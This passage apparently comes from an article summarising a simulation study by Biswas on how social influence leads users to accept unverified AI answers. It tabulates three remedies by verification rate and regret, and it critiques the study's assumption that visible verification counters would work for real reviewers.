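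Biswas made accepting unverified answers more attractive to users whose neighbors were doing it. With a poor AI and hard tasks, users chose to verify 29% of the time without this influence, but only 4% of the time when it was moderately strong. Biswas then tried three remedies at that strength. The last column shows regret, the average loss compared with the best available choice.

| Remedy in the simulation | Choices to verify | Regret |
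|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| Make neighbors' verification visible and influential | 100% | 0.07 |
| Weaken the influence of neighbors' unverified use | 17% | 0.20 |
| Make verification cheaper | 12% | 0.24 |

The perfect result for visible verification depends heavily on the settings. Biswas made its effect more than three times as strong as the harmful influence, and at lower strengths the recovery was only partial. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that making verification visible works better than making it easier. In a separate analysis of the same difficult conditions, the effort required to verify affected overreliance more than any other factor Biswas varied.

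The simulated users also had no supervisor and could not make token checks. Real reviewers could, so displaying how many files each person had opened might just spread the habit of opening files and closing them again. A better experiment would replace the counter on the office wall with a list of errors that reviewers had caught and the document that revealed each one, because a token check would rarely add to it.
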